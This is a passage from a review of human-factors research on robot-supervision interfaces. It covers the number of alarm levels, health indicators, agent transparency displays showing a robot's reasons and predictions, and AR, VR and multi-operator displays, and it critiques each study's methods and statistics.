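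A fourth level could not improve on 17. Half of the amber containers were faulty, so a student would get nine of them wrong whether the student repaired them all or ignored them all.

The fourth level still helped because students did not follow the best policy. Judging by their responses, they would have made about 35 mistakes with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four if they could not tell good containers from faulty ones within a level. With three levels, they repaired nearly a quarter of the yellow containers, and most of those repairs were needless. With four levels, they made almost all of these doubtful repairs on amber containers instead, for which repairing was no worse than ignoring.

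For a robot supervisor, the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Checking a healthy robot wastes a few seconds, while ignoring a failing one may lose it. If *F* is the cost of acting needlessly and *M* is the cost of missing a fault, the operator should act when the probability of a fault is greater than

F / (F + M).

If a miss costs three times as much as a needless repair, this threshold is 25%. The lowest total cost an operator could achieve on the 68 alerts, counted in needless repairs, would then be:

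| Cost of missing a fault | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless repair | 29 | 17 | 17 |
| Three times a needless repair | 39 | 39 | 29 |

In the second row, adding a third level does not help, because the operator should repair on both red and yellow. Adding a fourth does help, because it separates amber alerts, which now warrant a repair, from yellow ones, which do not. An indicator with four levels can therefore suit one job but have one level more than another job needs.

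### Four levels used as two

Wiczorek and colleagues noted that the students whose indicator had four levels may have treated them as two, repairing on red or amber and doing nothing on yellow or green. If so, they would have done just as well with an ordinary alarm that needed stronger evidence before it sounded.

The Berlin laboratory later tested this, with 59 students in the analysis. In that experiment, putting the alarm threshold in the right place mattered more than adding levels. The laboratory added a two-level alarm that sounded only when the four-level alarm would have shown red or amber. Its users missed fewer faults than users of any other version, even though the alarm itself missed more, because they responded to nearly every alarm. Of the 14 students with the four-level alarm, 10 ignored almost all the yellow alerts.

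In *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) report a similar result from an experiment closer to robot supervision, in which 100 university students did a simplified drone task. Students did not make better decisions with a graded alarm that alerted readily than with a two-level alarm that alerted less often.

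Adding levels beyond four has not shown much benefit. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared alarms with three, four and five levels in a laboratory experiment with 48 people. People made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but four and five did not differ significantly. Shurtleff (1991) tested alarms with four, six and eight levels on people identifying shapes as friends or foes, and found no significant differences among the alarms. Small experiments like these could miss a small benefit from levels beyond the fourth, but probably not a large one.

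### Levels that create extra checking

Unlike the Berlin students, who could not look inside a container, a supervisor can usually open a robot's video to see what is wrong. An intermediate level might lead them to check the video when they would otherwise have kept working on something else.

This may be what happened to the student pilots studied by Wickens and Colcombe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). They used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. One version of the display gave a single level of alert for predicted conflicts. A second version added a milder alert for aircraft expected to pass at three or four miles, the hardest cases to judge. Twelve pilots took part in each of two experiments,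 and every pilot used both versions.

The extra level did not improve conflict detection overall in either experiment. In the first experiment, it made steering less accurate (an average error of 282, compared with 265 without it, p < .05), mainly when alerts were visual. Pilots responded to conflicts sooner with the extra level when steering was easy, but later when it was hard. In the second experiment, where the software gave more false alerts, the extra level made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when steering was hard.

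Wickens and Colcombe had expected the milder alert to help pilots divide their attention, since pilots could leave less serious cases until later. But an amber border on the traffic display, which signals an aircraft that may or may not be a threat, also gives pilots a good reason to study the display. Wickens and Colcombe recorded how long pilots looked at each task but do not report whether amber alerts drew longer looks, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

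An extra level can also reduce checking. In an earlier experiment with the chemical plant, Wiczorek and Manzey let some students inspect a container before deciding. Students with a two-level alarm inspected 92% of the containers it flagged. Students with three levels inspected yellow-flagged containers just as often but only 37% of red-flagged ones, and repaired the rest immediately. They made about as many mistakes as the two-level group but completed more chemical orders. The red alert was reliable enough to act on without inspection, unlike either level of the two-level alarm.

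### The Robot Health Bar

Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, tested a three-colour indicator, but they compared it with no indicator rather than with an indicator with more or fewer levels. Eight people each supervised one simulated wheeled robot as it crossed a mock disaster site. The robot could drive itself between waypoints, or the operator could take over with a joystick. Obstacles, rough ground and laser scanner noise made the robot perform worse in places.

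The Robot Health Bar, borrowed from video games, combined several signs of trouble into a number from 0 to 1. It was green above 0.7, amber from 0.5 to 0.7 and red below 0.5. The colours blended into each other so that small changes near a boundary would not make the bar flicker. Throughout the run, operators also had to judge whether pairs of 3D objects on another screen were the same.

| Average | With the bar | Without the bar | p |
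|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the run in which health was below 0.7 | 61.9% | 78.0% | .17 |
| Share of that unhealthy time under manual control | 64.6% | 45.2% | .02 |
| Accuracy on the second task | 90.1% | 94.6% | .02 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 80.6 | 80.0 | .89 |

Operators with the bar drove the robot by hand for more of the time that it was unhealthy. Multiplying the averages suggests that, roughly, the robot was unhealthy and driving itself for about 22% of the run with the bar and 43% without it. But operators did worse on the second task with the bar, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the bar gave people one more thing to watch.

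Neither result is secure. The researchers did the runs with the bar at one site and the runs without it at another, so a difference between the sites could explain both results. They also made 13 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and their table gives the same t-value, 2.36, for every one. A result must exceed that value to be significant with eight people, so they seem to have printed the threshold instead of the results. They say that the bar reduced the time the robot spent unhealthy, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

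The most useful finding for choosing levels is one operator's comment that green and red helped show which way to control the robot, but amber was confusing because it was not clear what to do. The bar had three colours, but the operator had only two options, to let the robot drive or to take over. Amber could have meant "watch the video and be ready to take over", but the instructions said only that a redder bar meant a greater risk of failure.

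### Semantic indicators and a warning sound

Two years later, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, obtained more favourable results with a different kind of indicator. Their display gave scores from 0 to 1 for three features of the robot's surroundings: radiation, noise in the laser readings, and signs of human activity such as scattered belongings. The researchers call these scores *semantic indicators* because the scores interpret the scene instead of just showing sensor data. A warning sounded when a score went up.

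The robot followed a planned route through a simulated disaster site, and operators could take over to search for victims elsewhere. They also had to compare 3D objects, as in the Health Bar study. Sixteen people did a five-minute run with the indicators and another without them. The researchers analysed the data from 14, after excluding one who did not follow the instructions and another who never used the robot's autonomy and had "zero trust in any robot system".

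With the indicators, operators switched between autonomous and manual control sooner after the situation changed (p = .040), reported lower workload (p = .007) and trusted their own awareness more (p = .031). They did not do worse on the second task, but they also did not find reliably more victims (p = .10) or reach the endpoint in time more often.

The sound may explain why these indicators caused less trouble than the Health Bar. Operators could look away until they heard it, but they had to keep checking the bar because it changed silently. Participants in the Health Bar study asked for this kind of alert. However, Ruan and colleagues did not test the sound and the scores separately, so the sound alone might have produced the faster switching. One drawback of the sound was that some operators waited for the three-second warning to finish before they took over.

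This study shares some weaknesses with the Health Bar pilot. The runs with and without indicators again took place on different layouts, although operators' opinions suggest the layouts were similarly difficult. The researchers made 12 comparisons, and none of the three significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which would require p below about .004. They also trained operators to consider taking over when an indicator changed, so the faster switching partly shows that operators followed their training.

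Nobody tested what the operators knew, so the increase in trust is not evidence of greater awareness. The indicators may have improved both, or may only have made people more confident. The study also does not show how many levels to use, because the scores could take many values between 0 and 1 but the sound effectively reduced them to two conditions: nothing new, and something to deal with.

### Matching levels to actions

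The evidence supports giving an indicator a separate level only if the operator should do something different at that level. In the chemical plant, splitting the alerts was useful when it separated those worth acting on, or those that needed checking, from the rest. The Health Bar's amber level made neither distinction, at least for the operator who complained about it.

The rule gives different numbers for different states. Messages could reasonably have three levels, since a supervisor can ignore an empty inbox, read an ordinary message later and read an urgent one immediately. Physical damage may need only two if the supervisor would let a lightly damaged robot carry on as normal. With three levels each for messages and battery and two each for damage and connectivity, a robot would have 36 possible combinations, compared with 81 if all four had three levels.

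An operator who only has to know whether to step in can work from a summary of a robot's state, but needs the details to decide what to do next. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an interface for a contest in which one person managed a team of robots that explored on their own. Each robot had more than 30 sensors and statuses to track. The interface combined information about each robot's behaviour and mobility into one status, shown by a colour and a short description. A separate list of tasks showed when a robot needed the operator's help.

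Exact values are still useful for some decisions. A supervisor choosing which of two robots to send to the east wing may want to know that one has 80% of its charge and the other 55%, even if both indicators are green. The display could show these figures only when the supervisor selects a robot, so that nobody has to monitor them all the time.

The boundaries between levels also have to reflect what the operator needs to do, and fixed percentages often do not. Suppose 10% of a battery lasts five minutes and the robots travel at half a metre per second. At 10% charge, a robot 40 metres from the exit needs 80 seconds to get out and can keep searching for a while, but a robot 200 metres away needs 400 seconds and will run out of power on the way. A five-level charge indicator would show both robots at the same level, while a two-level indicator that took distance into account could have warned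 the supervisor in time to turn the second one round.

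## Showing a robot's reasons and predictions as well as its status

A battery warning that accounts for the distance to the exit already includes a prediction. Robots that plan for themselves can also report the reasons for their actions. If robot 3 turns back at the stairwell, a status display shows only that it has turned back, and the supervisor has to guess whether it is protecting its radio link, avoiding an obstacle or malfunctioning. Researchers call a display *transparent* to the extent that it shows a robot's status, reasons and expected outcomes.

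### A model based on situation awareness

At the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what a transparent display should contain. They based it partly on Endsley's model, and each kind of information supports one part of situation awareness:

| Information on the display | Example for robot 3 | Supports |
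|---|---|---|
| Status, goals and planned actions | Signal weak, turning back | Perception |
| Reasons, including the limits the robot is working within | The stairwell is blocking the radio | Comprehension |
| Expected outcomes and their uncertainty | Signal should recover in 20 seconds, four rooms left unsearched | Projection |

In Endsley's model, projection builds on perception and comprehension, but Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three kinds of information. They suggest that a supervisor in a hurry might need to know only what the robot plans to do and what will probably happen. By 2017, nobody had tested this suggestion, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency.

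Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to increase trust in general, because people should trust a robot less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. The aim is for operators to accept the robot's good decisions and override its bad ones. The researchers expected workload to rise because operators would have more to read, though software could offset some of this by doing calculations for them.

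### The Autonomous Squad Member in 2015

The laboratory tested the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated ground robot that travels with a group of soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 college students to watch the robot follow a preset route across a map. The students could not control the robot, so they were monitors rather than supervisors in Kaber and Endsley's sense.

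Fifteen students saw only the robot's status, shown by four icons that turned green, yellow or red. The icons covered perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Another 15 also saw zones on the map. Red zones marked possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and green zones marked favorable conditions such as clear radio or easy ground. The remaining 15 saw all of this plus a second set of icons, which predicted the robot's condition at the end of the route. Their zones also varied in opacity to show which ones were uncertain.

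The zones described only the robot's surroundings, though Boyce and colleagues treat them as the robot's reasons. Students had to infer that communications had worsened because the robot had crossed a jammed area.

The students answered eight questions, 18 times each, over six scenarios. The average scores were:

| Question | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
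| Which resources are green now? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| How many times have you stopped for questions? | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What hazard did the robot last cross? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
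| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The big differences are in the last three rows. However, the status-only group could not see the zones, so their correct answer to those questions was "I don't know". The researchers considered this unfair and left those questions out of the main comparison. In Billings's terms, the zones raised attainable awareness, which is useful but unsurprising.

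The main comparison used four questions that every group could answer from the screen. The groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0% on them. A combined test found a difference in the pattern of answers (p = .014), but no follow-up comparison on a single question was significant. Boyce and colleagues call this partial support for the idea that awareness increases with transparency, but that interpretation is hard to reconcile with the averages.

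The predictions had little chance to help students answer the eight questions, because none was directly about what would happen next. Students also may not have used the predictions much. When the researchers asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students with the full display named the current status icons, and none named the predicted ones. The two sets of icons looked alike, and Boyce and colleagues suggest making them more distinct.

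On one questionnaire, trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among students who saw status and zones, and fell slightly in the other two groups (p = .045 for the difference in trends). But the group with predictions had started higher and finished at 60.1, almost the same. Responses to another questionnaire showed no such pattern. Average workload ratings in the three groups were 38, 37 and 41, with no reliable difference. Boyce and colleagues say the study is best treated as a pilot.

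### What changed in the follow-up

The 60 participants in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) each used four displays, which makes differences between the displays easier to detect than splitting participants into groups of 15. They also had to watch a virtual environment for threats, so they had to divide their attention between that task and the robot.

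The simulated robot now carried supplies and chose its own actions, such as going round an obstacle or seeking cover. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews the Army's research, describes the displays. The simplest showed the robot's status, surroundings and goal. The next added an icon for the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. The third added the action's predicted effect on resources and arrival time, and the fullest also showed how uncertain the information was. For example, one solid red block and one faint one meant that the robot was expected to use few resources but might use a moderate amount.

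When the robot met an obstacle, the researchers used freeze probes to ask participants about its status, reasons and predicted outcomes. Perception was about the same with every display. Participants were better at projection when they had the robot's predictions than when they had its status alone or its status and reasons. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

The results for comprehension fit the model less well. People understood the robot's reasons better when predictions were added to a display that showed reasons. But adding reasons to a display of status made no reliable difference, although reasons are the information that should support comprehension.

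The extra icon may have added little because the status display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. Predictions may also help explain a robot's reasons. An operator who sees that a detour will take longer but save battery can guess why the robot chose it.

The improvement in projection calls for some caution because the display gave people the robot's own forecast. Someone who remembers the forecast will score as well as someone who understands the robot well enough to make one. If the forecast were wrong, a person who had only remembered it would repeat the robot's mistake.

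Trust was highest when the display included predictions, and workload ratings did not differ. The choice of display had modest effects, accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in awareness scores and 10% in trust. Selkowitz and colleagues also found more "cognitive processing" with the fuller displays, which suggests that people thought more about them without rating the work as harder. According to Bhaskara, *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern of awareness scores. That conference paper probably describes the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication.

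### Plans for several vehicles

Both squad-member experiments involved one robot. If ten robots each displayed their reasons and predictions, the supervisor would have ten explanations to follow. Planning software could instead coordinate the team and give a single explanation for the whole plan.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested this arrangement in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a simulated team of different types of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second choice. The recommended plan was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants received this information in messages, so they could catch the mistakes by checking the plan against the messages.

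Each person used three displays, for eight missions each. One gave only the plans. Another added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The fullest also stated what was uncertain, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara's review gives the rates at which people accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones. If *A* and *R* are these two rates, the share of all decisions that were right is

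(5A + 3R) / 8.

| Display | Correct plans accepted (A) | Wrong plans rejected (R) | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

A person who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time, and people who saw only the plans did little better. Showing the reasons helped people both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Showing uncertainty mainly helped them reject wrong plans. Workload and decision times did not increase. People trusted the software's decisions more, but they also rejected more of its mistakes, so they were not trusting it blindly.

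This is the best evidence that the model can help someone in charge of a team, but Mercado and colleagues tested participants' decisions, not their awareness of the vehicles. Someone can pick the better of two plans without knowing where every vehicle is. The explanations were also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a real robot that has misread its surroundings may give a false reason for a bad decision.

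Stowers and others repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface that separated predictions from uncertainty. People again made the best decisions with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to make them. Bhaskara notes that an early report of the results omitted the statistical details.

### A reason that helped and a detail that did not

Another Army experiment, led by Julia Wright, found that an extra detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. Participants guided a convoy of vehicles while doing other tasks, and software called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third received the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

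Participants in the first version of the experiment had information about their original route but not about the alternative. Those who received the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who received only the recommendation, and did not report a higher workload. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit. The age may have confused people, because fog reported an hour ago could have cleared or got worse.

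People used RoboLeader best when its message gave the reason but not the time, yet this was also when they reported trusting it least. A designer who chose among the three messages by trust ratings would therefore have rejected the most useful one.

In another version, where participants had information about both routes, seeing reasons did not help overall and seemed to worsen the decisions of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation, like the Bar-Ilan drawing, is probably most useful when it gives operators something they cannot easily find elsewhere.

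### Do people check the reasons?

More recent experiments at the University of Western Australia have examined whether transparency helps people catch mistakes. Software recommends one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission, and participants choose which to send based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. This task is closer to dispatching vehicles than to supervising a team already on the move.

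*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports on 131 students who each did 200 missions. The display always showed how much importance the software gave to each factor, and on half of the missions it also showed bar graphs of how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores. The software was wrong on 25% of missions because it had left something out, such as rain on the vehicle's path, or miscalculated its effect. With the graphs, a careful student could see the mistake, for example by noticing that rain shown on the map was missing from the calculation.

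Students accepted more of the correct recommendations when they had the graphs (p < .001), but did not reject more of the wrong ones. They decided faster, rated their workload lower and trusted the software more. Overall, they were better at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to agree with the software.

The lower workload fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that software could save operators effort by doing calculations for them. But having the calculations done for them may also explain why students didn't catch more mistakes. A graph that adds up the effects of rain and traffic saves time only if the operator relies on the total, because checking it means going back to the map and redoing much of the work.

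The software was no more reliable when it showed the graphs, so part of the increase in trust was arguably unjustified. But the graphs did help students use the software's advice, and the students may have had this in mind when they rated their trust.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested the effects of explanations and recommendations separately. They gave 142 students no extra information, the calculated scores, or the scores with the calculations behind them. Every student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, but they also made students worse at judging whether the information on the display was correct. This suggests that students examined the information less closely once they had an answer to accept. The extra information improved decisions only when students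 also had recommendations, so removing the recommendations was not a solution.

Letting people ask for the explanation did not solve the problem either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) expected people to read an explanation more carefully if they had chosen to see it. Across two experiments, participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but they did not use the software's advice any more accurately.

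The fuller display made decisions faster in these experiments but did not make them more accurate, even when everyone had to use it. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results with their group's earlier studies, they found that transparency improved accuracy, saved time, lowered workload and increased trust. The benefit therefore seems real on average but too small or variable to appear in every experiment.

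### Attention and unearned trust

The workload ratings give little support to the objection that transparency overloads people. Ratings did not rise with transparency in the squad-member experiments or in Mercado and colleagues' study, and they fell in some of the Australian studies. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a 2024 thesis on autonomous collision avoidance at sea, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance but not mental workload.

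However, ratings can miss some of the drawbacks. People took longer to decide in Stowers's experiment, and a few extra seconds per decision could matter to someone with several robots waiting. Many of the Australian participants also only had to choose vehicles. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier studies, transparency did not protect people's decisions from the effects of other tasks or severe time pressure, both of which are normal for a robot supervisor.

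The worry about trust has more support. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and others, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and increased awareness, but made people depend more on automation. Greater dependence is good when the automation is right. Suppose robots make 100 decisions, of which 95 are good, and a supervisor accepts 80% of the good ones and rejects 60% of the bad ones. If explanations raise acceptance of good decisions to 90% but don't change the rejection rate for bad ones, the supervisor makes about ten fewer needless interventions. But the supervisor still accepts two of the five bad decisions, and either could lead to the loss of a robot.

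Telling people how confident the software is does not necessarily fix this. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so there was no overall gain.

Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study rejected more wrong plans without accepting fewer correct ones. The display showed the source of the uncertainty, such as the effect of fog on speed, which gave people something specific to check. This may explain the result, although the two tasks also differed in other ways. It would be easy to test with robot 3. One group of supervisors would see that the robot was 60% confident of getting its signal back. Another would see that it had no map of the floor beyond the stairwell,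 which a supervisor with the floor plan could act on.

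## Status on a screen, on the robot or in a headset

Displays can show a supervisor the same facts about a robot in different places. A warning about robot 3's weak signal could appear in a list at the side of the screen, or on a label attached to robot 3 in the camera picture. A supervisor in the same building as the robot could also wear augmented-reality glasses, which draw graphics over the wearer's view, and see the label at the robot's location even through a wall.

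Attaching information to the robot should save people from having to match a map to what they see, which seemed to slow the Pittsburgh operators. But it might also draw their attention away from anything without a label.

### The same information on a phone and in glasses

Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, studied both effects at Duke University. Their 30 participants, 15 using a phone and 15 using glasses, worked alongside a single robot in the same room, so they were more teammates than supervisors.

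The task simulated a search of a collapsed building. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, moved ahead of the participant and scanned tables. The participant followed it to the tables it marked and did a word puzzle at each. Stacked boxes blocked the view between the two halves of the room, and the robot did not wait, so the participant had to keep track of where it had gone. The robot had no real autonomy, because a researcher drove it along a fixed path so that every participant would meet the same events.

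The phone showed a map with the participant, the robot, the next 4.5 metres of the robot's route and the way to the next table. The glasses showed the same map in a corner of the view and overlaid the information on the room. A red ball hovered over the robot and stayed visible through furniture, arrows on the floor marked the robot's route, and a dashed line led to the next table.

The researchers stopped the task three times while participants were walking between tables. The first freeze came just after a remote-control car drove out in front of them. The second came as they turned a corner towards a table they would have to duck under, and the third as another person walked in looking at a phone. Each time, participants answered six questions:

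| Freeze | Subject | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | Which way was it going? | Was it heading for your path? | Will it pass ahead of you or behind? |
| 1 | Robot | Where was it relative to you? | Was it getting closer or further away? | Could it hit you if you stood still? |
| 2 | Obstacle | Was there one at head height ahead? | Did your route go under it? | Would you have to duck? |
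| 2 | Robot | Was it in the other half of the room? | Was it closer than you to the next task? | Where will it go next? |
| 3 | Person | Was somebody coming in? | What were they doing? | What will they reach first? |
| 3 | Robot | Which way was it moving? | Was it heading for an area with active tasks? | Where will it go next? |

The glasses helped people perceive where the robot was. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew its position, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones (p = .02). The two groups did not differ reliably on the other two perception questions about the robot. Qu and colleagues think one question was too easy and people could answer the other by listening, because the robot was close by.

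The evidence for this benefit therefore comes mainly from one question. An exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about .05 for that question. The benefit is still easy to believe, because the red ball directly showed people the answer.

The glasses did not reliably improve comprehension or projection. Both displays showed only the next few metres of the robot's route, so to predict where it would go next, people probably had to remember which tables it had already scanned, and a ball above the robot does not help them do that.

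People with glasses also did no better on any of the nine questions about hazards. With 15 people in each, the groups usually had to differ by about six people on a question for the difference to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain or loss. Some questions also gave away part of the answer. Asking which way the car was going tells people that there was a car, so the answers don't measure how many had failed to see it.

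### What the glasses did to people's attention

The researchers tracked the eyes of 28 participants and calculated how they divided their looking time:

| Share of time spent looking at | Glasses | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Graphics drawn onto the room | 28.3% | None shown |
| The room itself | 29.8% | 29.4% |

People wearing the glasses spent far less time on the map, but nearly all the time they saved went to the graphics. Qu and colleagues had dimmed the graphics and kept them steady, hoping that people would follow the dashed line in peripheral vision while watching for hazards. But people looked straight at the graphics. This is a good explanation for the lack of improvement on hazards, although the researchers do not report whether people who looked at the room more also answered more hazard questions correctly.

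Before the first freeze, people with glasses moved their eyes more often and over larger distances. In Qu and colleagues' analysis, the speed of these movements accounts for only 14 percentage points of the glasses' 43-point advantage in locating the robot, yet they conclude that it accounts for all of it. The other 29 points were not statistically significant (p = .114), but with 28 people that is weak evidence that they were due to chance. The glasses may have shown people where the robot was and, separately, made them look around more because the graphics were spread across the room.

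People with glasses tended to be more confident than people with phones that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 against 2.47 out of 5, p = .09). They also agreed less that the display drew their attention away from the room (3.6 against 4.33, p = .050). A rating of 3 is neutral, so they were hardly overconfident. But if the difference in confidence is real, better awareness of hazards doesn't explain it, because theirs was no better. People wearing glasses always have the room in view, and may mistake this for monitoring it.

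Qu and colleagues suggest overlaying fewer graphics on the room, for example by replacing the continuous line with signs at important turnings. Practice may also help, because nobody in the glasses group had used see-through glasses more than once or twice. The comparison may also have been biased against the phone, because phone users had to wear the same glasses for tracking, and these blocked part of the peripheral vision they would normally use to spot hazards.

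### Labels on the robots or panels at the side

The Duke experiment involved one robot. An operator supervising several may not have them all in view, and can't see the labels on those outside the picture. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, compared labels with panels at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Eighteen students worked in pairs, each with an iPad, to move six objects across a room using nine real robots. The robots could surround a large object and push it to a chosen place by themselves, but the students had to direct the robots to move small objects.

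Each pair played for eight minutes with each of four displays. One put a direction arrow and a short text label over each robot in the iPad's camera view. Another put panels at the edges of the screen, with an icon for every robot and object and a log of the partner's commands. The third had both, and the fourth had neither.

Judging by the ranking scores, all 18 students liked having both labels and panels best and having neither least. They split 10 to 8 in favour of labels over panels. Patel and colleagues count this as confirming that people prefer labels, but a split that even could easily be due to chance. The number of points pairs scored did not differ reliably between displays (p = .135).

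The study measured awareness only by self-rating, with SART. Only two of the nine SART scales showed clear differences: the quantity and quality of information. This mostly confirms that people noticed when the display gave them more information. In a separate questionnaire, students rated labels highest for understanding what the robots were doing. For understanding their partner's intentions, they rated panels above labels, and both together highest.

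These differences may come mostly from what each display included rather than where the information appeared. The panels included the log and a way to reserve an object, so people could learn more about their partners from them. The panels also covered all nine robots, while labels appeared only on robots in the picture.

Labels did better when people worked remotely. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021), 14 people tried the same four arrangements with simulated robots in a web browser. Thirteen named the labels as the most useful feature, and labels got better ratings than panels on nearly every scale that showed a difference. The researchers suggest that people in the earlier study were too busy avoiding the robots on the floor to concentrate on the display. Those people could also see directly what a robot was doing, so they may have needed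 the labels less.

Scores again did not differ reliably, but most of the remote pairs finished early, which left little room for a better display to help. The paper also reports the same test result for scores in a separate experiment on communication, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

Both studies support using labels and panels together, at least in terms of people's preferences. A supervisor zoomed in on robot 1 would need the panel to learn that robot 3 is in trouble, and could then use the label to find robot 3 in the picture.

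### Supervising from inside a virtual scene

Remote supervisors cannot see labels on the real robots, but virtual reality can surround them with a computer-generated copy of the site. Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, tested whether this improves awareness. Their 24 participants watched replays of missions in which two drones looked for fires, dropped water on them and followed an intruder. Participants could not command the drones. Each watched one mission on an ordinary screen and another in virtual reality. The replay froze twice per mission, and participants answered ten questions each time.

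| Display | Average score, apparently out of 20 | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 14.91 | 853 |
| Screen with predictions | 14.33 | 915 |
| Virtual reality | 16.25 | 638 |
| Virtual reality with predictions | 16.46 | 740 |

People scored higher on awareness with the two virtual-reality displays than with the two screens (p = .042) and reported lower workload (p = .02). When the displays were compared individually, neither virtual-reality display gave reliably higher awareness than either screen. Showing predictions, such as a cloud of smoke around a drone at risk, made no reliable difference.

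Unlike the Worcester studies, this experiment tested what people knew. But the researchers warned participants ten seconds before each freeze, which gave them time to check on the drones, and Endsley's procedure is designed to prevent such preparation.

The screen showed the battery and current task of only one drone at a time, while in virtual reality each drone had its own status panel. Some of the benefit of virtual reality may have come from seeing both drones' status at once, which an ordinary screen could also provide.

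Labels attached to robots get crowded as the team grows. Butters, Jonasson and Pawar (2021), in *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, tried hiding some of them. Twenty-six people, half of them robotics professionals, directed nine simulated robots by pointing to where they should drive. One version of the display showed everything, and the other four hid information by type, distance from the user, or both.

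People ranked the full display best, with an average rank of 2.2 out of 5, and the version that hid information by both type and distance worst, at 3.4. The versions that used distance were less popular overall, perhaps because a flat battery matters as much on a distant robot as on a near one. Task performance did not differ reliably between versions, and Butters and colleagues did not test awareness. They acknowledge that the task did not overwhelm people even with the full display, so there was little room for filtering to help. Filtering might help people who supervise far more than nine robots.

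*HORUS* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025) shows a miniature 3D map of the site that appears to float in the operator's own room. Selecting a robot on the map opens a panel with its battery, speed and task. In a test, 20 people searched a corridor and its offices with two real robots. The ten who used HORUS took an average of 8 minutes 42 seconds, while the ten who drove using only pictures from the robots' cameras took 11 minutes 17 seconds.

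Both groups wore headsets, so this result does not show that a headset is better than a screen. Only the HORUS group had the map and could send a robot to a destination without steering it, and either advantage could have saved the time. The researchers measured usability and workload but not awareness.

### Two operators sharing a team

When two people share a team of robots, each also has to know what the other is doing. The 2026 version of HORUS colours a robot white when it is free, green when the operator controls it and red when the partner does, and the software blocks commands to a red robot.

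*A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) reports a study in which 18 pairs of people used the interface to search for ten tags with three simulated robots. The robots could drive themselves to a point, but people often had to steer them into rooms. Each pair searched once while standing around the same virtual map and once in separate rooms, where each person had a copy of the map.

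Pairs found about as many tags together as apart (3.94 against 4.22, p = .63), but people rated collaboration, including their awareness of what their partner was doing, much higher when they were together (5.29 against 4.09, p < .001). Of the 29 people who had a preference, 21 said it was easier to keep track of the mission and the robots when together.

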